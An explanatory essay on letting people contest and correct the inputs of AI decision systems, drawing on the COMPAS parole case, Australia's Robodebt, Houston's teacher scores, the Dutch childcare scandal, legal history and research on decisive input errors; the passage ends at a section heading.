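# Should AI systems let affected people contest and correct their inputs?

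## What does it mean to contest an AI system's inputs?

Banks, employers, welfare offices and parole boards use AI systems to make or help make decisions about people. A system's inputs are any information it uses about a case, such as a record, an entry on a form, or a document it retrieves. Some of that information is wrong, so a system that works exactly as its makers intended can still get a case wrong, for example because somebody ticked the wrong box.

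Contestation means challenging a past decision as wrong and asking for a review. Correction is narrower and means identifying one input as false and proposing the value that should replace it. US law has given people some rights of this kind since 1970, and European law followed. Since about 2017, a small research field has studied how to design AI systems that people can challenge.

### A disputed answer in a parole case

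In July 2016 a New York parole board refused to release Glenn Rodríguez, who was serving a sentence for second-degree murder. At sixteen he had taken part in an armed robbery of a car dealership that left an employee dead. Rebecca Wexler, then a lawyer at the Legal Aid Society of New York City, told his story in Washington Monthly's *Code of Silence* (2017). He had gone about ten years without a disciplinary infraction, had trained service dogs for wounded veterans, and had a job and a place to live waiting for him. One of the board's significant concerns was his "high COMPAS risk score for prison misconduct."

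COMPAS is a commercial risk-assessment tool made by Northpointe. It turns answers to a questionnaire, some from the prisoner and some from an evaluator, into scores on a ten-point scale. New York's version measured prison misconduct using the official disciplinary record and the evaluator's answer to question 19, on whether the person appears to have "notable disciplinary issues." Rodríguez's evaluator had ticked yes on question 19.

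Northpointe treats the weight of each answer as a trade secret, so Rodríguez could not calculate how much that tick had affected his score. Instead, he compared his results with those of other prisoners, and found one man whose answers matched his on everything but question 19. Then another prisoner with a "yes" got a reassessment in which only that answer changed, and that other prisoner's score fell from 8 to 1. Rodríguez complained in writing, and in September 2016 the rehabilitation coordinator replied that the answer "should be changed" and that the board should not see the original assessment again. No new assessment came. In January 2017 he went before the board with the same score, and this time he got parole.

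Rodríguez's case is a good one, but messier than people usually make it. The New York Times' *When a Computer Program Keeps You in Jail* (2017) reports that he could not explain the effect of the error without knowing the weights, or persuade anyone to correct it. In Wexler's longer account, he did explain the effect and got partway to having the error corrected. It is also unclear whether question 19 was a decisive input, meaning one that would have changed the decision if it alone had been different. It very probably decided the misconduct score, though the drop from 8 to 1 was in someone else's score. It is harder to say whether it decided the board's refusal to release him, since the board later released him with the score unchanged.

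### Facts, inferences, rules and machines

A person in Rodríguez's position might be objecting to any of several things, and they call for different evidence and different remedies.

The simplest complaint is that a recorded fact is false. Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, gives an example in his lecture slides, *Contestability*, from a 2016 federal appeals case, Barry v. Lyon. Michigan law barred "fleeing felons" from welfare. A database that used no AI wrongly listed outstanding felony warrants for Walter Barry and others, and the state refused them assistance. They sued and won. A clerk can look up whether a warrant exists, but Question 19 records an evaluator's opinion in the same format as a fact. Rodríguez could challenge it only because his conduct had been so plainly good. A prisoner with a middling record would have had no way to show that the "yes" was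 false.

An inference is something the system concludes about a person, such as "high risk." It can be wrong even when every record it is based on is right, and to show that, the person needs to know how the system derived it from those records. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, use the Rodríguez case to argue that "data input transparency alone is insufficient to help wronged defendants." Their study of COMPAS in Broward County, Florida, helps explain why. The tool collects 137 variables. If each entry independently had a 1 percent chance of being wrong, about three in four forms would contain at least one mistake. But the score for violent reoffending uses at most 26 of the questionnaire items, so most of those mistakes would not affect it, and someone who can see the form but not the formula can't tell which errors are worth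 contesting.

Rudin and colleagues also say that Rodríguez failed because he could not show that the error affected his score, but this fits poorly with Wexler's account. He did show it, by an indirect route that few prisoners could take, and the coordinator conceded the point, but no one would then rerun the assessment.

An AI system's inferences also become inputs when people or other systems use them to make decisions. In a New York State parole appeal, the state conceded that its administrative appeals unit had reported a prisoner's COMPAS ratings for history of violence and risk of absconding as "high" when both were "medium". The court required a proper review because the error was likely enough to have affected the outcome. The prisoner didn't need access to the COMPAS formula to contest the error, because the unit had copied the result incorrectly.

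Other people have accurate files but object to the rule applied to them. A Louisiana law lets the score from a tool called TIGER keep thousands of prisoners from early release. ProPublica reported that the tool relies on factors prisoners cannot change and ignores what they do to rehabilitate themselves. A prisoner there may find nothing in the file to correct and still object to the state deciding parole this way.

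Some people also object to the use of a machine at all, however good its data. *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) quotes a respondent to the Australian government's 2019 public consultation on AI ethics principles, who claimed that everyone has a right to "a final determination made by a person." Fixing an input would not satisfy this respondent. A right to correct inputs deals well with false facts and partly with bad inferences, but it does very little for people who object to the rule or to the use of a machine.

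### Who counts as affected

An affected person is someone a decision is about or who bears its consequences. That person need not use the system or even know it exists. Rodríguez never operated COMPAS. Northpointe built it, and the state was the deployer (the organisation that uses the system to make or support decisions). A prison employee filled in the form, and the board read the score.

Arguments about transparency often switch from one of these parties to another. Northpointe, answering its critics, pointed out that every agency using its tools has "full access to all risk variables, logic, scoring processes." Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) replied in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* that the agency does not include the person being scored. Both statements can be true, because a deployer may be able to see everything while the affected person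 sees only a number.

Sometimes one person is both user and affected person, as when a therapist consults a system that rates the therapist's own sessions. Sometimes a decision also affects someone the system has no file on. Rudin and colleagues mention a California defendant whose criminal history looked much shorter than it was because someone mistyped it into a scoring system. He was released before trial and murdered a bystander. The bystander had the strongest interest in a correct input but no way to know about it, and the defendant had no reason to point out the mistake. *Contestable AI by Design*, a 2022 proposal for building contestable systems, allows for such cases by calling for AI to be open to challenge by people "directly or indirectly impacted." Several of the Australian submissions called for lawyers and other groups to be able to contest on someone's behalf, and one called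 for including people whom an algorithm might affect in the future.

### One loan, five terms

Explanation, justification, recourse, contestation and correction are easy to confuse. In *Arguing with AI*, Diakopoulos (2026) distinguishes several of them using the example of a bank that declines a loan because the applicant's debt-to-income ratio is above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 40 percent and the bank's records show that the applicant pays $2,000 a month on debt from a monthly income of $4,000, a ratio of 50 percent.

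The explanation is the facts and the process that led to the refusal. The justification is why refusing is acceptable, given those facts. In Diakopoulos's example, it is a responsible-lending policy that protects applicants from debt they cannot afford. Recourse is advice on what the applicant can change to do better next time, which here means bringing her payments down to $1,600 a month and reapplying. Researchers have built tools that produce lists of such changes, which they call "flipsets." Lyons and colleagues note the criticism that recourse in this narrow sense assumes the decision was correct.

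Now suppose that $600 of those payments belong to a stranger with the same name. She corrects the total to $1,400, which makes the ratio 35 percent and puts her under the limit. If she had followed the recourse advice, she would have reduced her monthly debt payments by $400 unnecessarily.

A loan applicant contests a refusal when she asks the bank to reopen it. She may do so because its data about her needs correcting, but she could also accept every number and argue that a fair-lending norm should override the approval threshold. Conversely, the bank might correct its file and still refuse the loan.

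### The steps of a challenge

Diakopoulos describes an idealised challenge in six steps:

1. The system produces a harmful decision and the person learns of it.
2. The person may ask for an explanation.
3. The person considers whether a challenge is warranted, using the explanation and anything else available, such as documentation or audits.
4. The person argues for a different decision.
5. The system may offer a justification and argue against the challenge.
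6. Someone adjudicates, and either the decision stands or something changes in the decision or the system.

Rodríguez's case departed from this process early. The board told him that the score had counted against him, but neither he nor the board knew how COMPAS had arrived at it, so he had to do his own research among other prisoners. He made his argument in a written complaint. The dispute was never adjudicated, and in Wexler's account nobody defended the "yes" answer he was contesting.

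Diakopoulos expects real disputes to be messy, and cites a 2026 study of dozens of them in which operators denied responsibility, withheld information, played down the harm or stalled. The idealised version assumes that the challenger has the power to demand answers, which usually has to come from a court, a regulator, the press or an organised group. A challenge can also fail at the very start. Lyons and colleagues cite reports from the AI Now Institute, a research group, of US states that did not tell people that a decision had been made about them. They also cite a survey of 519 social media users, 230 of whom had appealed against a moderation decision. Many of those 230 could find no instructions for appealing, or never got a reply.

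The last step is human review, in which a person who has the evidence and the authority to change the decision reconsiders it. The coordinator in Rodríguez's prison had the evidence and agreed with him, but the score did not change. Diakopoulos argues that an AI system cannot and should not judge a challenge to its own decision, because the dispute is about norms as well as facts.

The six steps begin with a harmful decision, but people can also try to correct an input before one is made. By the autumn of 2016 Rodríguez was trying to fix the form before his next hearing. Anyone who can see their file can try to correct it before a deployer uses it, and the oldest legal rights in this area allow this.

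### From correcting records to contesting decisions

The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 gave Americans a right to learn what a credit bureau held on them and to dispute it. In the same year, the US Supreme Court decided Goldberg v. Kelly, which Bellovin treats as a foundation for contestability. The Court ruled against New York City, which had stopped a man's welfare payments without a full hearing. It held that when a government's action depends on findings of fact, the person affected must get to see the evidence and have a chance to show that it is untrue.

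An advisory committee to the US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare applied these ideas to computers in 1973. After hearing more than 100 witnesses, it concluded that computers were making it much easier for record-keeping systems to affect people than for people to affect the systems. Its report, *Records, Computers and the Rights of Citizens*, proposed a code with five principles. No system of personal records should be secret. People should be able to find out what a record says about them and how an organisation uses it, to stop it from being used for a new purpose without their consent, and to "correct or amend" it. The fifth principle required organisations to make sure their data were reliable enough for their intended use, whether or not anyone complained. The IT Law Wiki traces the US Privacy Act of 1974 and the privacy guidelines of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries,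 to this code.

European law extended people's rights from the record to the decision itself. A 1995 directive restricted decisions that a machine makes alone, and its successor, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), strengthened the safeguards. Where the GDPR allows such a decision because the person consented or a contract requires it, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the outcome. A separate GDPR right, rectification, lets people have inaccurate personal data corrected.

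In computer science, Tad Hirsch and colleagues proposed contestability in 2017 as a design principle for a system that evaluates psychotherapists' work. They recommended testing the system to improve its accuracy, providing explanations and confidence scores that let users trace a result, training users, and continuing to monitor for systemic faults. Much of the later work also focused on professionals. *Shaping Our Tools*, which Mulligan co-wrote, argued that contestability has advantages over transparency and explainability as a remedy for black-box systems, and that it would do more than current laws and professional standards to keep professionals actively engaged with the software that advises them. Hirsch and Mulligan also co-wrote *Contestability in Algorithmic Systems* (Kluttz, Vaccaro and colleagues, 2019), which included the people affected by a system's decisions and argued that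 contestability could help build the system's legitimacy.

By 2021 some researchers thought people were using one word for two projects. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) separates "contestability," which lets expert users question a tool, from "contestation," which lets the subjects of a decision challenge it. A clinician who overrides a bad suggestion is already present and has the authority to do so, while Rodríguez had neither advantage.

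The draft principle in the Australian consultation promised people a way to challenge "the use or output of the algorithm," which, read literally, leaves out the inputs. Lyons and colleagues found 65 submissions that touched on contestability. Microsoft thought "the algorithm" was too narrow and wanted the principle to cover the whole AI system, while others wanted to add training data and decision rules. The respondents did not agree on what contestability was, but most pictured the existing procedures for complaints about human decisions, with a human doing the review.

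## Why let affected people correct the inputs, and why not?

Australia's Robodebt scheme and a lawsuit by schoolteachers in Houston, Texas, are good tests of the arguments about correcting inputs, because in both cases a public body acted on a computed figure that the people affected had reason to doubt. Under Robodebt, Australia's welfare department sent out automated debt notices that, the government later admitted, had no proper legal basis. The scheme was in its fourth year in April 2019, when the government asked the public how people should be able to challenge an algorithm.

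### Who knows the facts, and who has to prove them

The simplest reason to let people correct a deployer's records is that they know things about their own lives that the deployer does not. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) describes how Robodebt worked between July 2015 and November 2019. The department took a person's income from tax records, spread it evenly over a period, and compared the fortnightly figure with the income the person had reported while on benefits.

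Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for the first half of a year, A$26,000 in all. She then lost her job and claimed benefits for the second half, truthfully reporting no income. Averaging her income over the whole year gives A$1,000 a fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight she was on benefits.

The tax figure in this example is correct, but the fortnightly figure is an inference that the department treated as fact. The person whose income it was could see the mistake. Deanna Amato, who brought a test case against the scheme in 2019, told a royal commission how obvious the error in her debt was, according to The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*. Professor Whiteford, who analysed the department's data for the commission, had warned about averaging in 2017. He told ANU Reporter, in *Income averaging key source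 of mistaken Robodebt debts*, that he had thought at the time "they can't possibly have done that."

Proving the mistake was harder. The department told people to explain the discrepancy, and anyone who failed to do so owed a debt. In earlier years, compliance officers examined the file and used their legal powers to get information from employers, according to a passage from the commission's report that Self-Employed Australia reproduces. Under Robodebt, recipients often had to find payslips and bank statements from several years back. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out that the department could have compelled others to produce them.

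A chance to correct the record can shift the work of checking data from the deployer to the person harmed. It also favours people with time and money. Lyons and colleagues list cost, time and ignorance of legal rights among the reasons people don't take decisions to court. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) describes many welfare recipients as marginalised or vulnerable and "ill-equipped" to challenge a debt. Under the Robodebt scheme, the government wrongly claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected money from about 381,000 of them, nearly nine in ten. The Canberra Times opinion column *Robodebt defeat is great news for the quiet Australians* says thousands never disputed their debts because they could not imagine the agency being so wrong.

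Some people did manage to answer. The 2021 judgment excluded about 202,000 class action members from compensation because the department had worked out their debts from payslips, bank statements and other information they had supplied. For them the correction process worked roughly as it should, and some of them really had been overpaid.

The best reply to the objection about cost is that the problem lies in who bears the burden of proof, and a legislature can put that burden on the deployer. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the agency not start or continue recovering a debt while someone is disputing it, unless a law expressly says otherwise. The 1973 US advisory committee had already made accuracy the record-keeper's job. A right to correct inputs is valuable in addition to that duty, but without the duty a deployer can skip the checking and point to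 its dispute form.

Another weakness of relying on what people know is that they have little reason to report a mistake that helps them, and some will file corrections they know are false. Their corrections will therefore catch errors that hurt them much more often than errors in their favor, and a deployer that wants accurate files still has to look for the favorable errors itself.

### A chance to answer the evidence

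The legal argument applies even when the affected person has no information that the deployer lacks. Goldberg v. Kelly gave people the right to see and answer the government's evidence, and the Houston case tested what that right requires when the evidence is a score from secret software.

From 2011 to 2015 the Houston school district rated many of its teachers partly by EVAAS, a statistical model it licensed from the software company SAS. The US District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017) describes the model, which compared the growth in test scores of a teacher's students with the statewide average for the same grade or course. SAS's software produced a raw score, which was divided by its standard error (a measure of its statistical uncertainty), and the result was sorted into one of five ratings. A teacher at −1.99 was rated "below" expected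 growth and one at −2.01 "well below," though the teachers' expert saw no meaningful difference between them. The district set a goal of keeping no more than 15 percent of the teachers it rated ineffective.

The court asked whether a teacher could check that her score was correctly calculated from the right data. It treated whether a correctly calculated score measures good teaching as a separate question. SAS kept its method secret even from the district, which did not audit the scores. The teachers' expert had far more access to the code than any teacher did and still could not reproduce the scores.

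Texas law already let these teachers bring a representative, hear the evidence, cross-examine witnesses and present their own evidence if they faced dismissal. None of this helped much against a number they could not check. The court relied on a 1982 case about two air traffic controllers who had lost their jobs over urine tests. The samples no longer existed, so the controllers could not have them retested, and an appeals court overturned their dismissals even though they had been able to question the laboratory's director.

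In May 2017 the court let the teachers' claim go forward, but it did not think SAS should have to publish its formula. The court wrote that if a public agency's secret algorithm is incompatible with due process, the remedy is to overturn the agency's policy "while leaving the trade secrets intact." The case settled before trial. In October the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over these scores as long as the teachers could not independently test or challenge them, according to the union's account in the American Federation of Teachers' *Federal Suit Settlement*. The district had already stopped calculating the scores, and the settlement did not give any teacher a corrected one.

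The US Constitution's due process rules bind only governments, so a teacher at a private school could not have brought this claim. *The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) argues for a right to contest AI decisions, in addition to system-wide regulation. The right would be modelled on due process and adapted to newer technology. The paper sorts possible designs along two axes. The first runs from rules to standards. A rule might give a lender 30 days to answer a dispute, while a standard might require a "reasonable" answer and leave a court to decide what is reasonable. The second runs from procedure (a right to be heard) to substance (a right to a particular kind of result). Houston shows the risk of a procedural right, since its teachers had hearings but no way to use them.

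*A Right to a Human Decision*, an article in the Virginia Law Review, considers four possible justifications for a general right to have a human decide, including people's interest in taking part and being given reasons, and finds that none of them works. It proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead. A lending model is well calibrated if, among applicants it gives a 30 percent chance of default, about 30 percent do default. Calibration protects even people who would never file a dispute. But a model can be well calibrated over 10,000 applicants while a few of their files contain a stranger's debts, and its overall calibration doesn't help those few. The article's argument is also about who decides, and a machine could rerun a corrected file without human involvement in the decision.

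### What review costs

The Houston district told teachers it would not recalculate a score because changing one teacher's information would mean paying to re-run the analysis for the whole district, and the new run could change every other teacher's results. The court found the possible changes to other teachers' results more troubling than the expense, and wrote of the system's "house-of-cards fragility." If one wrong entry can alter everyone's score, leaving it uncorrected means everyone's score may be wrong.

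One fair objection is that reviewing challenges takes time and money. A reviewer who spends an hour on one file keeps the next person waiting. When US courts decide how much process someone is due, they weigh the burden on the government along with the risk of error and the likely value of extra safeguards. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* argues that a challenge to one decision can uncover errors in many others and so save money in the long run.

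Robodebt supports this reply. The government promised to refund the A$751 million it had collected, and it paid A$112 million in the first settlement in 2021. In June 2026 the Federal Court approved another A$475 million in compensation, plus up to A$60 million to run the new settlement. Asking employers about a sample of cases in 2015 would have cost very little by comparison.

But Robodebt led to a class action, and most wrong decisions do not. A deployer that refuses to review its decisions will usually keep the money it saves, while the people it wrongly decided against bear the loss. Review can benefit the public overall even when it loses the deployer money, which is a reason to make it compulsory.

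Reviewers can reduce delay by first asking whether the disputed input could have changed the outcome. For example, a reviewer concerned only with COMPAS's violence score could set aside complaints about the many answers that don't affect it. This sorting works only if the deployer knows which inputs its system uses, and Houston did not.

### Being heard

The psychologist Tom Tyler, who studies procedural justice, found that people accept decisions more readily, even unfavorable ones, when the authority explains itself in terms they understand and is neutral and respectful. Abiri (2026) applies this finding to AI in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, and argues that accuracy alone will not make people regard a system's power over them as rightful. Abiri says they also want to know who made the rules and to have a credible review when something goes wrong.

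The US Supreme Court made a similar point in Carey v. Piphus (1978), which the Houston court quoted. It said that due process exists to give a person "a feeling that the government has dealt with him fairly" as well as to prevent mistakes.

A process can serve one of these two purposes without the other. If a hearing makes people more willing to accept a decision, it can do so even when the decision is wrong, and a deployer could offer a polite appeal that never changes anything. Robodebt is a difficult case for this argument because too many people accepted their debts, when they needed someone to notice that the debts were false. Tyler's finding is a good argument for adding stated reasons and a hearing to a process that already corrects errors, but a poor argument for creating the process. Abiri's own proposal would do more than make people feel fairly treated, since it includes impartial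 reviewers with access to the system, published timelines, and remedies that fix the rule as well as the outcome.

### When a challenge exposes a wider fault

*Recommendations for Government Development and Use of Advanced Automated Systems* (Landau, Dempsey et al., 2024) calls contestability "a valuable way to discover systemic errors." Robodebt shows that contestability does help people discover such errors, but that discovering them may not be enough.

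In March 2017, less than two years after the scheme began, Carney, a law professor and member of Australia's Administrative Appeals Tribunal, first ruled against it. Other tribunal decisions also rejected averaging as a basis for a debt, but the scheme ran for more than two and a half years after Carney's ruling. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that the official who ran the department's internal reviews admitted she had never read a 2017 finding that the debts were legally unenforceable. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* quotes the royal commission's findings that the department felt free to reject the tribunal's reasoning and kept the rulings from being published by not appealing them.

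A recipient who won at the tribunal got a ruling on one debt, and the department kept averaging other people's income. The government admitted that the scheme was unlawful only when Amato brought a test case. The class action then won compensation for hundreds of thousands of people, including many who had never disputed anything.

The royal commission's recommendations are meant to repair this link. The agency would identify tribunal cases that raise significant legal or policy issues and bring them to senior officials, and the tribunal's successor would publish such decisions. The recommendations also call for deployers to open their business rules and algorithms to independent experts. These measures would cost little, and without something like them, a right to correct inputs will mostly help the people who use it.

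### What one file cannot show

Between 2013 and 2019 the Dutch tax authority wrongly demanded that thousands of families repay childcare benefits. Its algorithm treated dual nationality as a sign of risk. A mother who asked to see her file would have found her nationality recorded correctly, so she would have had no error to correct. Only someone who could compare many files or read the rule could have seen the discrimination, which an audit confirmed in 2019.

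Affected people can sometimes make the comparison themselves, as Glenn Rodríguez did among his fellow prisoners, but few are in a position to. The better reply is to let groups contest. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* calls for the law to recognise several forms of a group right to contest AI systems. Individual disputes can also help if someone collects them, because 300 complaints about the same field in a form are evidence that no single complainant has.

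Correct inputs can also produce a wrong result if the rule applied to them is wrong. Until 2020, Australia's welfare department used another method, called income apportionment, which started from people's own payslips. It spread the pay over days outside the period the law allowed, and so credited people with earnings on days they hadn't worked. The University of Sydney's *The ghost of Robodebt* (2025) reports that the Commonwealth ombudsman later found the method unlawful. Someone could have checked every payslip in her file, found them all accurate, and still been credited with the wrong earnings.

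The Houston teachers also challenged the rule directly, arguing that the scores had no rational connection to good teaching. The court replied that the Constitution lets governments use "blunt tools," and it dismissed that claim along with two others.

As a remedy for people in this position, *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) argues that a decision-maker should not presume that a data-driven rule fits a given person, and should apply it only after taking due care to rule out that she is an exception. The paper notes that one lending model may use an applicant's zip code while another ignores it, so the same person can be approved under one rule and refused under another even though nothing about her has changed.

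Correcting inputs cannot change a rule directly, but it can do so indirectly. Although the Houston teachers could not defeat the scoring rule by arguing that it was irrational, they got the district to stop dismissing people under it by asking to check the arithmetic.

### How operators respond

Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026), in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, studied 43 disputes over AI, including the Houston and Dutch cases. They drew on a public database of AI incidents, earlier research and news reports, and kept cases in which identifiable people made specific demands of an identifiable organisation. Their sample therefore leans towards disputes that reached the press or a court, and would not include a case where a bank quietly fixed a wrong address.

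Affected individuals took part in 26 of the 43 disputes, but they acted without a union, public-interest group, regulator or similar ally in only two. In one, a customer whom Air Canada's chatbot had misled about a fare won compensation. The other, a lawsuit over voice recordings at McDonald's drive-throughs, ended without any real change. In other disputes, advocacy groups and unions supplied money, lawyers and publicity. Even the Houston suit, backed by a union of more than 6,100 members, took three years, and the district paid $237,000 towards the union's legal fees, as American School & University's *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method* (2017) reports.

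Pi and colleagues sort what people contested into five categories: outputs and decisions, system design, the setting in which an organisation uses AI, institutional practice, and infrastructure such as data centres. A dispute can fall under several. Institutional practice comes up in 29 of the 43 cases and a particular output or decision in 15. Wrong inputs have no category of their own, perhaps because disputes often start with one harmful decision and grow into an argument about the whole system, or because a simple data error rarely makes the news.

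Operators pushed back in six ways:

- **Denying responsibility.** Workday, whose software screens job applicants, argued that employers made the hiring decisions. Air Canada argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity.
- **Denying or playing down the harm.** An executive at a US eating-disorder charity accused a user of inventing complaints about its chatbot, and the charity later had to acknowledge the problem.
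- **Restricting who can complain, and where.** Arkansas argued that people whose home-care hours it had cut must finish its internal appeals before suing. The state's supreme court disagreed.
- **Defending the algorithm.** Arkansas officials called theirs "much more objective" than human assessors.
- **Keeping it secret.** Idaho claimed that the formula behind its disability-care budgets was a trade secret, much as Houston had with its teacher scores.
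- **Conceding a little, or late.** Arkansas made adjustments for individual plaintiffs while resisting an audit of the system.

Some of these defences may be sound in a given case. Pi and colleagues accept, for instance, that a human operator is sometimes to blame. The last tactic matters most for a right to correct inputs, because whoever runs a faulty system can protect it by fixing the files of the people who complain loudest and leaving the rest alone.

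Clear evidence of harm and a ready alternative made a quick result more likely. Britain could fall back on teachers' assessments when it dropped an algorithm for grading school-leavers within days in August 2020. Idaho had no such alternative. People who relied on the state for care sued in 2012 over cuts to their budgets, and when the state invoked trade secrecy, they argued that it had denied them a meaningful chance to contest the cuts. A 2017 settlement required the state to replace the budget tool and improve appeals. In March 2025, with the work still unfinished, a court held the state's health department in contempt and appointed an outside official to supervise it.

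## When does a wrong input justify overturning a decision?

The Houston and Idaho disputes became arguments about whole systems. Someone who has found one wrong entry in her own file has the smaller problem of showing that the entry matters. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, try to state exactly what she would have to show.

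### Three versions of one decision

Freiesleben and colleagues hold a decision-maker to its own aims. A bank wants to lend to people who will repay, and a school wants to fail students who cheated. Neither can observe this directly, so both estimate it from features, meaning the recorded facts and measurements that a model takes in. For a loan applicant, that leaves three things to compare:

- The true outcome: whether she would in fact repay the loan.
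- The warranted decision: approve her if p(x) > τ. Here p(x) is the real probability of repayment among people with her true features x, and τ is the threshold the bank has chosen.
- The actual decision: approve her if p̂(x̃) > τ. Here p̂ is the model's estimate of p, and x̃ is her features as the bank has recorded them.

A decision is "normatively contestable" if it doesn't match the true outcome, such as when a bank refuses a loan to someone who would have repaid it. It is "epistemically contestable" if it doesn't match the warranted decision. "Normative" refers only to the bank's own goal, so a decision can be correct in both senses and still be unfair.

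Suppose a bank lends only to applicants whose probability of repaying is at least 0.5, and 100 applicants each have a true probability of 0.4. The bank refuses them all, although about 40 would have repaid. Those 40 refusals are wrong about the outcome but justified by the evidence, because the bank accepted errors of this kind when it chose its threshold. Since the bank never lends to these people, nobody finds out which 40 they were. An applicant who contests a refusal can therefore rarely prove that the bank got the outcome wrong, and usually has to argue about what decision her features justify.

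An actual decision can depart from the warranted one because the model estimates the probability badly or because the records are wrong.

### Testing whether an error was decisive

A hypothetical lender estimates the probability of repayment as 1/(1 + exp(−z)), where z = 1 + 0.02 × income − 0.03 × debt, with income and debt in thousands of dollars. It approves anyone whose probability is above 0.5, which means z must be above zero. An applicant earns $50,000, and the lender's file shows debts of $80,000. The table shows the result for that debt and for two other amounts that might be the true one.

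| Debt | z | Estimated probability | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 (recorded) | −0.4 | 0.40 | Refuse |
| $70,000 | −0.1 | 0.48 | Refuse |
| $20,000 | 1.4 | 0.80 | Approve |

If she really owes $20,000, the recorded debt was a decisive input, because correcting it alone turns a refusal into an approval. If she owes $70,000, the record is wrong but not decisive. Correcting the record would change the outcome if her true debt is below about $66,700.

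Freiesleben and colleagues state this test as a theorem. It assumes that the model always makes the warranted decision when given the true features. If an applicant can prove that her true features are x, not the x̃ the model used, and the model decides differently on x, then the actual decision is epistemically contestable, because the lender made the opposite of the warranted decision.

That premise assumes a lot, since no lender's model gets everyone right. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that a lender who denies it casts doubt on the model it relies on. This is a good reply in a negotiation, because a lender can hardly use a model to refuse people and then reject the same model when it would approve them, but it doesn't make the premise true. However, the proof only requires the model to be right about this one applicant's corrected file, which is less than the theorem assumes. A lender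 might still dispute that the model is right about her, for instance because it has had few customers like her, but it would then need some other basis for refusing her.

An error can be worth fixing even when correcting it wouldn't change the decision. Suppose the applicant who actually owes $70,000 asks how much debt to pay off before she reapplies. Using its incorrect file, the lender would tell her a little over $13,000, but she would only need to pay off a little over $3,300.

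Several errors can together change a decision even if correcting any one of them would not. Suppose the applicant's true debt is $70,000 and her true income is $60,000, not the recorded $50,000. Correcting only the debt gives 0.48 and correcting only the income gives 0.45, so she fails in both cases. Correcting both gives 0.52, and she passes. A reviewer who tests one disputed entry at a time would wrongly dismiss both of her complaints.

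The applicant can run such tests herself only if she can see her file and try other values in the model. Freiesleben and colleagues call this "what-if" access. The person specifies a limited set of relevant inputs, and the deployer returns the model's estimate for each. Glenn Rodríguez had to improvise something similar by finding prisoners whose answers differed from his only on question 19. Freiesleben and colleagues think European law arguably already gives people a right to this access, and they acknowledge that it might expose company secrets. It could also help people learn which false answers would improve their results. A deployer could reduce both risks by rerunning the corrected file itself and reporting the result, but the applicant would have to trust that report.

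What-if access is less useful when a person makes the final decision, because it shows only how the score would change. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment on 19,545 applications to a selective US university. They built two similarly accurate models that put more than 70 percent of applicants in different tenths of the score range, and randomly chose which model's score admissions officers saw. Showing officers the more favorable score made no meaningful difference to an applicant's chance of admission. These officers read whole applications, and the university never rejected anyone on the score alone, so the result may not carry over to an office that relies more on scores. Lee and colleagues also cite research finding that Virginia judges gave longer sentences to defendants with higher risk scores. When a person made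 the decision, a corrected score is a reason to decide again, but it doesn't prove that the decision would have been different.

### Why an explanation isn't enough

Deployers are more likely to offer a person an explanation than access to the model. Three common explanation methods change the inputs and observe the output. A counterfactual explanation gives a set of inputs close to the person's own that would have led to a different decision. LIME fits a simple linear formula to the model's outputs for cases similar to the person's. The sign of each weight shows whether raising that input helps or hurts. Anchors looks for a rule, such as "long loan and low account balance", under which the model nearly always makes the same decision in similar cases.

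People can compare such explanations with common sense. Freiesleben and colleagues trained a decision tree on 1,000 German credit records, deliberately overfitting it. The tree refused an applicant who requested 1,344 but would have approved the same applicant at 1,382. LIME, an explanation method, also indicated that requesting more helped. That looks absurd, and the tree was indeed poor. It was right on about 68 percent of test cases, while approving everyone would have been right on about 70 percent.

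But the applicant can't conclude that the tree should have approved her. If the two requests deserve the same answer, either the refusal at 1,344 is wrong or the approval at 1,382 is, and the explanation doesn't show which. Freiesleben and colleagues call such a decision "somewhere contestable", meaning that the model makes an unwarranted decision somewhere near the person's case, as most models do.

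The proof is an artificial example, slightly adapted here. Each applicant has a single feature x between 0 and 1, and the true probability of repayment equals x. The threshold is 0.5, so the warranted decision is to approve people above 0.5. The model's estimate is 2x for x below 0.5 and 2 − 2x for x of 0.5 or more, so it approves people between 0.25 and 0.75. An applicant at 0.20 gets an estimate of 0.40 and is refused. She receives a counterfactual explanation that at 0.26 her estimate would have been 0.52, enough for approval. She objects that 0.20 and 0.26 are nearly the same and deserve the same decision. She is right, but both deserve a refusal because both are below 0.5. The error she has found in the model is that it would approve an applicant at 0.26.

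LIME proves even less, because it can expose wrong probabilities where no decision is wrong. Someone at 0.60 in the same example gets an estimate of 0.80 and is approved. LIME correctly shows that a higher x lowers the model's estimate, although a higher x actually makes repayment more likely. The model has this relationship backwards but still makes the warranted decision for everyone within 0.1 of this person.

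The argument against Anchors is less convincing. Freiesleben and colleagues pair an anchor with a "reason rule", a condition that really is sufficient for approval, and conclude that a conflict between the two shows only an error in a nearby case. But if the applicant herself meets such a condition and the bank refused her, the refusal is wrong, and she doesn't need an anchor to prove it. Their counterexample avoids this because the person in it doesn't meet the rule. In practice, it is hard to find a rule that is truly sufficient. A very high salary may seem sufficient until the bank learns about the applicant's debts.

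### When equally good models disagree

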